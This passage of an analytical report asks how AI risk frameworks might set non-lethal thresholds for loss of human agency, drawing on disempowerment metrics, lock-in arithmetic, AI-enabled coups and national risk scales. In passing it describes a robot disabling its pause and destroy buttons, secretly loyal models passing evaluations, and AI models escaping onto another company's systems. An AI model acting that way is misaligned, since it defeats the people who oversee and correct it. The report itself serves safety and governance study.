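They also worked out some less welcome consequences. A robot with a pause button and a destroy button would generally disable the destroy button, because destroying the robot would permanently deprive people of its help. If it considered itself very helpful, it might disable the pause button too. The robot would count the loss of control over a machine as a gain in human power, which is a strong reason for people to keep the off switch outside its calculation.

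The measure also requires a list of possible goals, a model of how people behave and a model of how the world responds. Nobody has these for a country, though they are much easier to get for a single office. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much events reflect a person's goals, using only how often the person succeeds and how often they would succeed by chance. With the standard formula for comparing two such rates, an official who succeeds 75% of the time, against 50% by chance, again gets 0.19 bits.

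If a benefits office found that its officials' decisions took effect only 75% of the time, that figure alone would be good reason to suspend the system responsible. Expressing the result in bits would help mainly for comparing systems that offered different numbers of choices.

### Choosing to hand decisions over

The officials might have asked for the system, though. If they let it settle routine claims, they lose direct influence over each one, but they may also pay more people correctly, which was their aim.

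Sharma and colleagues therefore do not treat deference or the loss of a skill as disempowerment. A sailor who relies on GPS and forgets how to steer by the stars has lost a skill but can still get home. Chin and colleagues similarly argue that someone can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes an index for people who take advice from an AI system:

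disempowerment = value attainable alone − value attained with the adviser

Both values are based on the person's original aims. In an invented example, if a saver could have reached a value of 60 alone and reaches 80 with advice, the index is −20, which is a gain. The paper also models how much the saver could still secure without relying on the advice, an amount that can shrink as the adviser's influence grows. It doesn't cover cases where the adviser changes what the saver wants, which it leaves for later work.

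Delegation can serve someone's present aims and still leave them less able to pursue different ones. Suppose the imaginary country's government could keep its benefit rules or change them, and would succeed at either 80% of the time. After it hands the work to AI, it can keep the rules with 98% reliability but change them only 20% of the time (these numbers are also invented). Heitzig and Potham's formula gives

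before: log₂ (0.8² + 0.8²) = 0.36 bits

after: log₂ (0.98² + 0.2²) ≈ 0 bits

A government that likes the current rules is better off and would say so, even though it has lost almost all its power. It may not notice the loss until voters elect someone with other plans. A useful measure of agency therefore has to include goals that nobody currently holds, which again raises the question of which goals to include.

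### Economies, cultures and states

Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen to a whole society. Voting and consumer choice give people some influence over the systems they live under. People also have influence because those systems need them, and AI could remove that need.

Wages have made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI does most of the work, people lose their main source of income and the ability to strike.

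Harmful ideas have so far depended on human hosts, so ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear. AI systems could create and spread such ideas without that limit. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument, calls this a great point.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to one that is funded by oil revenue and can ignore its citizens.

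Disempowerment can be relative, where people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, or absolute, where they struggle to meet basic needs. A count of deaths and financial losses would miss the relative form.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario leaves out conflict. Every feedback loop in the scenario makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that in practice people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so the future could branch or reverse.

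Kulveit and colleagues do expect some resistance, but they think competitors would displace companies and countries that held back. They also think a government with advanced AI could predict unrest and suppress it. Jedlička's objection seems strongest for the early years, when people can still withhold their labour. It is weaker later, because past movements often relied on the leverage that AI would remove.

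Other critics think people could keep their influence by owning shares in AI companies, or that governments could tax the profits and distribute them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that redistribution makes citizens dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. They also cite the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

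A further objection is that obedient AI systems would warn their users and help them keep control. How reassuring this is depends on whose instructions the systems follow, because a system that obeys a company or a ministry serves that organisation's goals.

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators that could help settle some of this. Each has an obvious way of misleading.

| Indicator | What it might reveal | How it could mislead |
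|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Whether the economy still needs people's work | It can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and people may still own the companies |
| Major decisions made mainly by AI, and spending without supervision | Whether people still direct organisations | A person may formally approve decisions without examining them |
| Share of popular content made mainly by AI | Who shapes culture | People may have chosen the ideas and used AI only to produce the content |
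| Complexity of laws | Whether citizens can understand the rules they live under | Laws were complicated before AI |
| How well elections and other democratic mechanisms work, which democracy indices already try to score | Whether citizens can change policy | Elections can stay fair while winners lose the ability to carry out their plans |

An official who approves 1,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, yet the share of decisions made without human review would be zero. A better test might be to plant known errors among the decisions and count how many the official catches.

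Kulveit and colleagues would also track how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are. The Claude study, published in January 2026, provides a little data on this. Sharma and colleagues examined 4,150 conversations with signs of moderate or severe attachment and found that users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist or a romantic partner. The data cover users of one company's product, and the researchers did not follow them from one conversation to the next.

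The Gradual Disempowerment Index project aims to track lost agency over time, but Kulveit and colleagues leave open where the critical thresholds lie. Even with an agreed threshold, a national indicator would be a weak reason to stop any particular deployment. If labour's share of income fell from 60% to 50%, no single supplier's model would have caused the drop. The drop would be a better reason for a government to change its taxes or its own use of AI. The case for suspending a particular system would be much stronger if officials in a single ministry had stopped catching planted errors.

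*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale for effective human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence). The scale is conceptual shorthand and does not specify how influence is distributed among people. Each score also describes only one moment, so a score of 0.2 could belong to a country that recovers within ten years or to one that never does.

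## Can irreversible lock-in be given a threshold?

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki add a second quantity because a score for human agency describes only one moment. H is the level of agency at a given time, and Q is the probability that people avoid a permanent loss of agency once a hazardous process has begun. Losing agency and later regaining it counts as avoiding a permanent loss.

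H can be high when Q is low, or low when Q is high. A country under martial law after an earthquake has a low H for a month, but its Q is high if the soldiers are certain to return to barracks. Q may be low even in a country that has a high H because it just held a free election, if its army is about to switch to machines that obey one man.

A threshold based only on H would treat the earthquake as a catastrophe, and the machines would not cross it until they were in place. Using permanence alone would include many harmless things. Jedlička illustrates lock-in with railways, where hardly anyone minds that the gauge, the distance between the rails, has been very hard to change once standardized. Britain settled its "gauge war" by statute in 1846, and in the United States the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty incompatible ones.

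A rule that used both level and permanence could require a company to hold back a deployment if it made the following true:

P(H stays below a for at least T years) > b

Here a is the lowest acceptable level of agency, T is how long a loss must last to count, and b is the highest acceptable probability. The rule needs the probability of the whole event because, as the Sienickis warn, Q alone can mislead. Suppose a country faces ten equally likely crises, eight recoverable and two permanent, so Q is 80%. A new safeguard then prevents six of the recoverable ones. Two of the remaining four are permanent, so Q drops to 50% even though the country is safer.

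### How AI could make a political order last

The standard account of lock-in is *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly anything a human mind can.) They call a feature of the world locked in at a certain time if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls this the best definition he knows, but points out that it sets no exact threshold, because nobody has specified how much uncertainty is "notable". The definition also doesn't require escape to be impossible, since the people in power may be able to change course but never do so.

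Dictatorships have usually ended because the dictator died and the successor had other ideas, soldiers refused an order, the population revolted, or a foreign army invaded. MacAskill summarizes how AI could remove most of these causes. A ruler could write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, and give that system control over robot police and soldiers. Copies would be stored in several places so that no single attack could destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, the ruler would reload the original from time to time to check that they still followed the constitution. If its meaning were disputed, the regime could ask its founder.

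*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that leaders with loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would need far fewer human supporters, and could use AI to search enormous amounts of data for dissenters. MacAskill thinks a later regime might not need surveillance. If most of its citizens were artificial beings, their designers could have made them approve of the regime, and a survey would then find nearly everyone content.

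The economist Robin Hanson objects in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, that immortality doesn't keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change, and software changes too. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he named lock-in as a weak point of that argument and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

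Reloading the original system partly answers Hanson's objection, since no city can consult an exact copy of its founders. But the original would have to apply old rules to situations its makers never imagined, and its rulings there might surprise them. We also don't know how stable a model's values can be. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) suggests that a model may eventually settle into a fixed identity, which would make it more predictable if its developers chose that identity, but harder to correct if they didn't. The paper proposes warning thresholds for this, including one for how little the model's internal features still change, but writes them as symbols and gives no numbers.

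### Coups and their warning signs

A lasting regime first has to take power. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how a small group might use AI to do so. AI systems in the army or civil service could be openly loyal to one leader, or secretly loyal to someone who had tampered with their training. A few people could also have exclusive access to the most capable systems. Secret loyalty is a particular problem for a company that relies on testing. *Here Are The Pathways*, a survey of lock-in risks from the group Formation Research, describes a model that passes the standard evaluations because its hidden loyalty becomes active only in certain circumstances.

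In a July 2025 interview on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Davidson listed signs to watch for. The interview transcript appears in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*.

| Warning sign | Who is best placed to check it |
|---|---|
| The lead of the top AI companies over one another and over openly available models | Outside testers |
| Whether a company shares its strongest capabilities with the public or with several trusted institutions | The company |
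| The revenue and wealth of individual AI companies | Anyone who can read their accounts |
| How much government and military work AI does, and how well guardrails stop it from helping with illegal power grabs | Governments and their suppliers |
| Whether legislators, judges or the public can see how companies and the executive use dangerous capabilities, such as weapons design | Legislators and judges |
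| Fair elections, press freedom, censorship and surveillance | Researchers who already score democracies |

Davidson said he didn't have an "amazing answer", and he gave no numbers. Most of the signs concern how easily someone could seize power. Military automation also affects how long they could keep it, because soldiers who might refuse to join a coup might also later help end the regime.

He guessed that the United States has about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup within 30 years, compared with perhaps 2% from existing political trends without AI. These figures don't cover how long the new rulers would last. If people had a 2% chance of removing them each year, the chance of a coup that lasted a century would be about 1.3%. If the yearly chance of removal were 0.1%, the chance of a century-long coup would be about 9%.

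One reader commented on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* that an attempted coup would also make it easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems and could not easily use people to check them. If so, the guardrails that stop a model from helping plotters also protect against losing control of the model, and a company that treats coups and loss of control as separate risks will undervalue those guardrails.

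### How many years make a regime permanent?

The arithmetic behind the 1.3% and 9% is simple. If a regime has a constant chance h of being reversed each year, its chance of surviving T years is

(1 − h)ᵀ

| Yearly chance of reversal | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 13% | About 2 in a billion |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

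A threshold for lock-in depends on what "lasting" means. One definition collected in *What is lock-in?* requires a property to be very likely to hold for "a very large amount of time". Formation Research takes it to mean centuries or longer, and concedes that even a precise definition would be extremely hard to put into practice.

Suppose a regulator settles on a century and calls a regime locked in if it has at least a 90% chance of lasting that long. Then h must be no higher than about 0.105%. To show this from past cases with 95% confidence, a researcher would need enough years of observation, n, that a regime with a higher h would almost certainly have fallen at some point:

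(1 − 0.00105)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 2,850

That is 2,850 regime-years without a reversal, for example 57 comparable regimes that each lasted 50 years. One reversal would raise the requirement to about 4,500 regime-years. If the regulator wanted a 90% chance that the regime would last a thousand years, the researcher would need more than 28,000 regime-years without a reversal.

No such record exists, because nobody has yet lived under a regime that AI enforces, and earlier regimes lacked the technology that is supposed to make the difference. Watching one country doesn't help much either. The imaginary country that handed its decisions to AI went twenty years without a reversal, which rules out only yearly chances of reversal above 14%, at the same level of confidence. Even a century without a reversal would rule out only yearly chances above about 3%.

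The assumption that h stays constant is also doubtful, and dropping it makes matters worse. A regime that is replacing its soldiers with robots becomes harder to remove each year. Suppose two regimes both start with a 2% annual chance of reversal, which stays the same for the first and halves every ten years for the second. After a decade, the first has an 82% chance of still being in power and the second has 86%, so a historian could hardly tell them apart. But the first will eventually fall, as any regime with a constant h above zero must, while the second has a 74% chance of never falling.

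Permanence is therefore close to impossible to measure directly. The Sienickis reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argue that failure to recover by some date doesn't prove a loss permanent, and that anyone who calls it permanent has to explain why every realistic way of recovering would remain unavailable. An assessor who has measured only the failure to recover by a certain date should report just that. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage that "irreversibly" raises the odds of catastrophe has the same problem, since a reader could check whether the increase lasted at least fifty years but not whether it was irreversible.

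### Counting the ways back

If assessors can't observe h, they can at least examine its components, which are the means people use to reverse a political order. They can test each one while it still exists.

| Means of reversal | Evidence that it works | How it could fail without anyone noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Governments lose office, and their successors change policy | The ministries can no longer carry out a new policy |
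| Courts | The government obeys rulings it dislikes | Judges take advice from the system they are supposed to review |
| Strikes | A stoppage wins concessions | AI could keep the service running, but nobody has tried a strike recently |
| Rival powers | Other states or regions can resist, or shelter opponents | They all depend on the same AI supplier |
| Shutdown | Operators switch the system off in a drill, and essential services continue | The switch works, but no one dares to use it |

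Counting the remaining ways to reverse a regime could mislead. Suppose, using invented figures, that each year elections have a 1% chance of reversing it, strikes 0.5%, courts and rival powers 0.2% each, and shutdown 0.1%, and that these chances are independent. Together they come to about 2% a year, so the regime has a 13% chance of lasting a century. That chance rises to 61% if the regime abolishes elections and makes strikes useless, which leaves three ways to reverse it. It rises only to 22% if the regime instead removes the other three, even though that leaves two.

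The least realistic assumption is that the means of reversal are independent. A court order, an election result and a shutdown command all need someone to carry them out, and if the same automated civil service does this for all three, one software update can disable them all. The Sienickis argue that adding safety measures of any kind helps little if they share a weakness. A model that would become a common component of several means of reversal therefore deserves more caution from a company than its test scores alone would justify.

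Drills can provide estimates for parts of the chain. The Sienickis propose estimating the probabilities that people detect a dangerous process while there is still time to act, that they can then stop it, and that they restore essential functions after a disruption. If inspectors catch 80% of planted faults in time and operators correct half of those, 40% of the faults get fixed, and a regulator could set a minimum for that figure. Success with small planted faults wouldn't guarantee success against a regime that wanted to prevent correction.

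People can also lose a way back by forgetting how to use it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models a society that depends on AI and finds a critical level of AI capability beyond which human ability drops suddenly. After the AI is removed, ability is harder to recover than it was to lose. The paper compares this to a bacterium that lives inside insects and has lost about 87% of its ancestral genome over some 200 million years. When AI capability is 0.9 on the model's scale, doing 20% of tasks without AI, or one day in a five-day week, preserves 92% more human capability than doing none without it. This gain may still be small in absolute terms, since a society that would otherwise keep a tenth of its old ability would keep about a fifth. Unlike most claims about lock-in, the model makes predictions that researchers could test in a single profession.

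Another way back is that somebody disagrees. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) treats lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, and derives an exact threshold for when it happens in a simplified world where people and AI systems learn from each other:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1

N is the number of agents, and λ₁ and λ₂ are how much people trust AI and how much AI trusts people. In the simulations, beliefs moved towards the truth when the left side was 0.9, but all 15 runs settled on a false belief when it was 1.1. With 101 agents, raising both kinds of trust from 0.095 to 0.105 is enough to change the outcome from the first to the second. Nobody knows these trust levels for a real society, so the paper proposes an observable sign instead, a loss of diversity in a group's beliefs. This sign is ambiguous, because beliefs also become less diverse when everyone learns something true.

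### Asking experts

A regulator could instead ask experts how long a loss of agency would last. Experts can consider things that no indicator captures, such as whether the generals dislike each other, but their accuracy is hard to check. Suppose one expert thinks a regime has a 2% chance of reversal each year and another thinks 0.1%. Both would expect ten years to pass without a reversal. Ten years without a reversal in any of ten similar regimes would be strong evidence for the lower figure, since the higher one implies only a 13% chance of that happening, but by then ten countries might be stuck.

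The problem is worse for broader forecasts. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. The estimate makes his view clear, but it's hard to imagine an observation in the next twenty years that would show it was wrong.

Questions about the near future would be more useful, such as whether the government will obey the next court ruling against it, or whether the tax office could work for a week without its AI systems. Forecasters can be scored on these within a year, and a regulator could give more weight to those who do well. Extending their forecasts from a year to a century would still require judgement, but experts could be asked to name the means of reversal they expect to survive, and other people could check those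 answers.

### When people want something to last

Some lock-in is deliberate and widely admired. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would remove its protection of human dignity or its basic democratic principles, because its drafters had seen a dictatorship established by legal means. A permanent ban on slavery gives everyone else far more choices than it takes from would-be slaveholders. A threshold based only on persistence would count both as harmful.

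MacAskill calls a version of this the "lock-in paradox", in which people may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a much more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias that a central authority strong enough to restrain competition between values might itself freeze them. This danger is real, but it applies much more to a world government with an army than to a human dignity clause enforced by independent judges.

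AI would make both good and bad arrangements last longer. In the interview that The Cognitive Revolution republished, Davidson said that if AI systems throughout the economy, the government and the military upheld the balance of power, a coup might become impossible unless most people wanted one. He would still let a majority change the systems' rules, even to abandon democracy. AI could also enforce treaties between countries indefinitely, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that such a treaty could persist even if both sides came to regret it. For example, two countries might welcome a treaty that made their border impossible to violate, but regret it if the river marking the border changed course.

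An assessor could therefore ask whether the people bound by an arrangement can still revise it. Davidson's democracy passes this test, and so would a treaty that lapsed after thirty years unless both sides renewed it. The German clause fails because no majority can lawfully repeal it, which many Germans would regard as its purpose. A threshold for lock-in would need to exempt such rights, and whoever drafted the exemption would be deciding which rights should be permanent.

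## How do other fields set thresholds for harm without deaths?

Several governments grade damage to their institutions, although they can't measure how long it will last either. The Netherlands, Switzerland and the United Kingdom each have a national risk assessment, in which officials and outside experts imagine disasters such as floods, cyberattacks and pandemics and score the consequences on a fixed scale. All three count deaths as well as some harms that kill no one. Political scientists use a cut-off to decide when a country is losing its democracy, and competition authorities use one to decide when a merger might give a company too much power.

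### The Dutch scale for damage to democracy

The most detailed of the three official scales is in Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), a guide by a network of Dutch research institutes and intelligence services. The scale has 18 criteria, and only one is the number of deaths. Each criterion runs from class A (limited) to class E (catastrophic).

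Two of the criteria concern loss of control. One covers territory that the state can no longer use or govern, and the class depends on area and duration. Losing between 100 and 1,000 square kilometres is class A if it lasts a few days and class D if it lasts half a year or more, before an adjustment for population density. Stix and colleagues wanted two such axes for AI but had to use the same dollar figure for both.

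The other covers unwanted access to computer networks. Assessors score the intrusion itself and put any costs or outages under other criteria. If OpenAI's models had broken into a Dutch energy supplier instead of Hugging Face, the intrusion would have counted even if they had taken nothing. For minor organisations, such as a local bakery, an intrusion counts only if it is also serious enough to score on another criterion.

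For damage to democracy, assessors grade the harm to each of five parts of the constitutional order as none, limited or considerable. They count only structural damage, so one disrupted session of parliament would not qualify. The table applies this scale to the bloodless coup, in which a defence minister uses AI to take over a democracy, and to the imaginary country that gradually handed its decisions to AI. The grades are illustrative judgements, and those for the coup assume that the new rulers put some pressure on the courts.

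| What assessors examine | When damage is "considerable" | Bloodless coup | Gradual hand-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected representatives | It affects a large share of politicians, or voters abandon elections en masse | Considerable | Limited or considerable |
| Public administration | It affects a large part of the administration | Considerable | Considerable |
| Public order and security | It affects a large part of the security services, or the state loses its monopoly on force in several places | Considerable | None |
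| Independent courts | It affects a large share of judges, or politicians breach the separation of powers | Limited | Limited |
| Constitutional rights | Lawmakers confirm the loss, or people cannot use their rights across a substantial area | Considerable | None |

The class then depends on how many of the five parts are damaged and how badly. The overall grade is "considerable" if at least half of the damaged parts have considerable damage, "limited" if none has more than limited damage, and "average" otherwise.

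| Overall grade | 1 or 2 parts damaged | 3 or 4 parts | All 5 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A | B | C |
| Average | – | C | D |
| Considerable | C | D | E |

The coup is class E even though nobody has died, because it damages all five parts, four of them considerably. It would still be class E if the courts were undamaged, because under a special rule, considerable damage to four parts is enough.

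The hand-over damages three parts. It is class C if only the administration has suffered considerable damage, and class D if the elected representatives have too. It is also class C if the damage to all three is limited, because limited damage moves up one class when it lasts more than half a year. So the hand-over can be rated on this scale, whereas it falls outside most of the companies' definitions of severe harm.

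An assessor could also give the hand-over no score. The guide defines damage as an obstacle to an institution's functioning, and its examples include intimidation, bribery, disinformation and public distrust. The imaginary country has none of these, and its ministries run more smoothly than before. The score depends on whether "functioning" means paying benefits on time or being able to carry out a new government's policy, and the guide doesn't settle that.

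The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's criteria for social and political stability are meant to predict possible consequences for society. The network acknowledges that, unlike its criteria for deaths or costs, they do not use measurable units. Two assessors can therefore follow the same rules and assign different classes, but they would still have to say which of the five parts they disagreed about.

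### The Swiss put a price on lost confidence

Switzerland assigns prices to political harms, even those with no obvious price, such as a stolen election. Under the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National risk analysis methodology* (2026), experts score each disaster on 12 indicators, each with up to eight classes, and the office converts the results into francs. The table shows three of the indicators. A person-day is one person affected for one day.

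| Class | Deaths | Disruption of public order and security (person-days) | Loss of public confidence in government | Price of the lost confidence (francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Up to 10 | Up to 100,000 | A few days, over an issue of medium importance | 27 million |
| A2 | 11–30 | 100,000–300,000 | Up to a few weeks, over an issue of medium importance | 87 million |
| A3 | 31–100 | 300,000–1 million | Up to a few weeks, over a significant issue | 270 million |
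| A4 | 100–300 | 1–3 million | A few to several weeks, with large demonstrations | 870 million |
| A5 | 300–1,000 | 3–10 million | Several weeks, with isolated mass demonstrations or even strikes | 2.7 billion |
| A6 | 1,000–3,000 | 10–30 million | Several weeks, damaging general confidence | 8.7 billion |
| A7 | 3,000–10,000 | 30–100 million | Several months, damaging general confidence | 27 billion |
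| A8 | Over 10,000 | Over 100 million | Lasting, severe or even irreversible | 87 billion |

If the government confined all of the roughly nine million residents to their homes for 12 days, the disruption would total 108 million person-days and reach the top class. At 500 francs per person-day, that is 54 billion francs. The office values a death at 7.4 million francs, so the curfew would count about as much as 7,300 deaths.

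With prices like these, an analyst can put a non-lethal harm into the same formula as a lethal one. Suppose an AI model raises the yearly chance of a coup by one in 10,000, and a panel thinks the coup would destroy public confidence for good (the probability is invented). The added harm is

0.0001 × 87 billion = 8.7 million francs per year

That is slightly more than the price of one death.

The office sets the price of lost confidence by convention. For harms that it can only describe in words, it uses the average value of the property losses in the same class, not an estimate of what the Swiss would pay to keep their trust in government. Each class is worth about three times the one below, so a panel that chose one class too high would roughly triple the result. The top class has a fixed price but no upper limit, so a crisis of confidence that lasted ten years could be assigned the same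 cost as one that never ended.

Public confidence is also a poor measure of control. A popular strongman might increase confidence in the government while making himself impossible to remove. If the citizens of the imaginary country trusted its AI systems completely, this indicator would show no harm.

The Swiss procedure for using experts may be more useful to AI companies than the prices. Six to 25 experts attend each workshop. For most indicators, including public order and confidence, they write down their estimates before hearing anyone else's, which makes them less likely to copy the first number mentioned. The people with the lowest and highest estimates then explain their reasoning, and everyone may revise. If the group still can't agree, the office uses the average or the median. It keeps the individual estimates private, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

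The office decided what matters partly by looking at what the Swiss Federal Constitution protects, and chose its indicators accordingly. The Dutch scale also refers to constitutional rights and freedoms. A company that sells its model in a hundred countries has no single constitution on which to base that choice.

### The parts of the British scale that AI companies left out

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* scores disasters from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including damage to essential services, security and international relations, as well as behavioural effects such as public outrage. It gives sample figures only for deaths, casualties and cost.

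| Score | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Fifty deaths would be "moderate" on the British scale, and so would a loss of a billion dollars, which is less than a billion pounds. Catastrophic risk under California's SB 53 therefore begins in the middle of the scale, while OpenAI's figure of thousands of deaths falls at the top.

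The Frontier Model Forum cited the figures in the bottom row of this table as an example of how governments define severe risks, but it did not mention the other five dimensions. The government definition that this industry group cited as good practice therefore includes political and social harms that most company definitions omit.

Covid-19 severely tested the British scale. The scale could measure mass death, but officials had applied it to the wrong disease, because the government's planning scenario for a pandemic assumed something like influenza. Afterwards, the government broadened the scenario and added an indicator for its own ability to deliver services. It evidently thought deaths and costs did not describe all of the damage.

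The register published in July 2026 has a new entry on interference in democracy, which covers attacks on election infrastructure, harassment of candidates or voters, and leaks of hacked information (Infosecurity Magazine, *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*). AI itself is not rated on the five-step scale. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) classes AI's evolving impact as a "chronic" risk, which gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, and the government assesses such risks by a different method. A separate AI risk register includes scenarios of loss of control, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

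An older British method was meant to keep both kinds of risk on one scale. According to an internal paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials had to describe a chronic risk as an increase over a stated period so that they could score it the same way as a flood. For the imaginary country, they would ask how much control its government had lost in the past five years, which is easier to answer than when control disappeared.

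### When a democracy starts to decline

V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts every year how democratic each country is. Its electoral democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and covers free elections, the right to vote, freedom of association and expression, and whether voters choose those who govern. V-Dem's dataset of regime changes, compiled by Seraphine Maerz and colleagues, turns a falling index into an "episode of autocratization" by fixed rules:

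- an episode can begin in any year when the index falls by at least 0.01
- it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10
- it ends after five years without another fall of 0.01, or sooner if the index rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.10 over several

Suppose a country's index falls from 0.80 to 0.78, 0.75, 0.72 and then 0.69 over four years. After three years it has lost 0.08, and researchers would record nothing. In the fourth year the loss reaches 0.11, and they would record an episode that began three years earlier. This method has a serious weakness for anyone worried about gradual disempowerment, because a country that lost 0.009 every year would never have an episode, even though its index would fall from 0.80 to 0.62 in two decades.

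Democracies that cross the threshold do tend to collapse. In 2021 Vanessa Boese and colleagues counted 59 episodes that had begun in democracies since the early 1990s, and such episodes ended 36 democracies over the same period. But collapse itself also lowers a democracy's index score, so in the fastest cases the country crosses the threshold only as its democracy collapses, and the threshold gives no warning.

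V-Dem usually seeks at least five experts for each question that requires judgement. Experts may rate the same conditions differently, so a statistical model adjusts for how strict each one is. V-Dem publishes a range of plausible values with every score, but the rules for episodes use only the central estimate. If the errors are symmetrical, a measured fall of exactly 0.10 is as likely to be an overestimate as an underestimate, so a country just over the threshold may differ little from one just under it.

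Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that the experts may have become gloomier. They looked at measures that need less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of the worldwide decline in democracy that expert scores show. Researchers at V-Dem replied that they found little evidence of growing bias among their experts, and that simple measures miss subtler damage. Both sides could be partly right, since a leader who controls television may be able to weaken democracy without cancelling an election.

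The imaginary country would do well on either kind of measure because its governments lose elections, its press is free, and voters chose the people in office. V-Dem's scores would reflect the defence minister's coup as soon as data for that year were available, because he cancelled the next election.

### Merger rules use a proxy for power

American competition authorities want to stop mergers that would give a company too much power over prices. They can't observe that power before the merger happens, so they start with how concentrated the market is. They square each company's percentage share and add up the results:

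HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. If six companies have shares of 25, 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5%, the index is 2,000. A merger between the companies with 15% and 5% adds 2 × 15 × 5 = 150 points, bringing it to 2,150.

Under their 2023 guidelines, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. The example meets both conditions. Under the 2010 guidelines, with thresholds of 200 and 2,500, the same merger would have deserved scrutiny but not a presumption of harm. The 1982 guidelines had used 100 and 1,800, the same thresholds as in 2023. Officials have raised and lowered the thresholds as their views on mergers changed, and the system has kept working.

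Merger review can use rough numbers because the concentration index doesn't decide the case. The merging companies can argue that one of them is about to fail or that new competitors would soon enter the market. In 1990 a federal appeals court allowed a merger between makers of underground drilling rigs, although the index had risen from 2,878 to 4,303. The market was tiny and its figures were volatile, the buyers were sophisticated, and other firms could enter.

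Lawyers argue about which products belong in a market because a company with 60% of one market may have only 6% of a broader one. Measuring a government's dependence on an AI supplier would raise the same problem, since a supplier might handle 5% of the government's decisions but every decision about who receives a pension.

The index would also miss the hand-over. If a dozen AI suppliers had equal shares of the imaginary country's business, the index would be about 833, far below the threshold. The suppliers would be competing with one another, but the government still couldn't do without them.

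### What an AI company could borrow

A company can use a stepped scale to grade a coup without claiming to measure freedom precisely. Expert panels could do the grading. Preferably, they would write down their estimates first, as the Swiss rule requires, and publish their uncertainty, as V-Dem does. As in merger law, a rough score may be a good reason to examine a model even if it would be a weak reason to ban it, because a false alarm would take up some time but the company could still show that the worry is unfounded.

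British planners also connect thresholds with action. For every risk rated catastrophic, the UK government has internal plans that indicate when the Cabinet Office should take charge of the response. These thresholds apply once an emergency is under way, whereas a company has to decide before it releases a model.

National risk assessors also have an easier starting point. They start with a scenario, such as a coup, and estimate how bad it would be. An AI company must first work out whether a model that can write software and answer questions makes a coup more likely. The Swiss also revise their assessment about every five years, while an AI company may release dozens of models in that time.

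None of these methods can attribute a political harm to one model. V-Dem can show that a country has become less democratic, but not how much any company's product contributed. Merger rules come closest, because the 150 points in the example all come from one deal, but those points measure concentration, not harm. The 2023 guidelines let officials examine a series of small acquisitions together, which works when one company is the buyer. In the imaginary country, a dozen companies sold the products, and a Dutch panel that put the hand-over in class D would have no rule for dividing the blame among them.

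## How could a framework include a non-lethal threshold, and what speaks against it?

To use methods like these, a company would need a clause in its framework that states what triggers it and what happens next. The clause could limit how long people may take to stop a model, grade possible outcomes on a stepped scale, cap the probability of an irreversible loss, or send certain cases to an outside panel. Each of these options gives different results for the three test cases: the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face, the defence minister's bloodless coup, and the country that gradually handed its decisions to AI.

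### How quickly can people stop the model?

A clause on the state of control might read:

A framework could, for example, commit the company to halting a model within ten minutes of its first unauthorized action and accounting for at least 99% of its running copies, both in drills and in real incidents. If the company failed, it would suspend use of the model until it had passed two unannounced drills.

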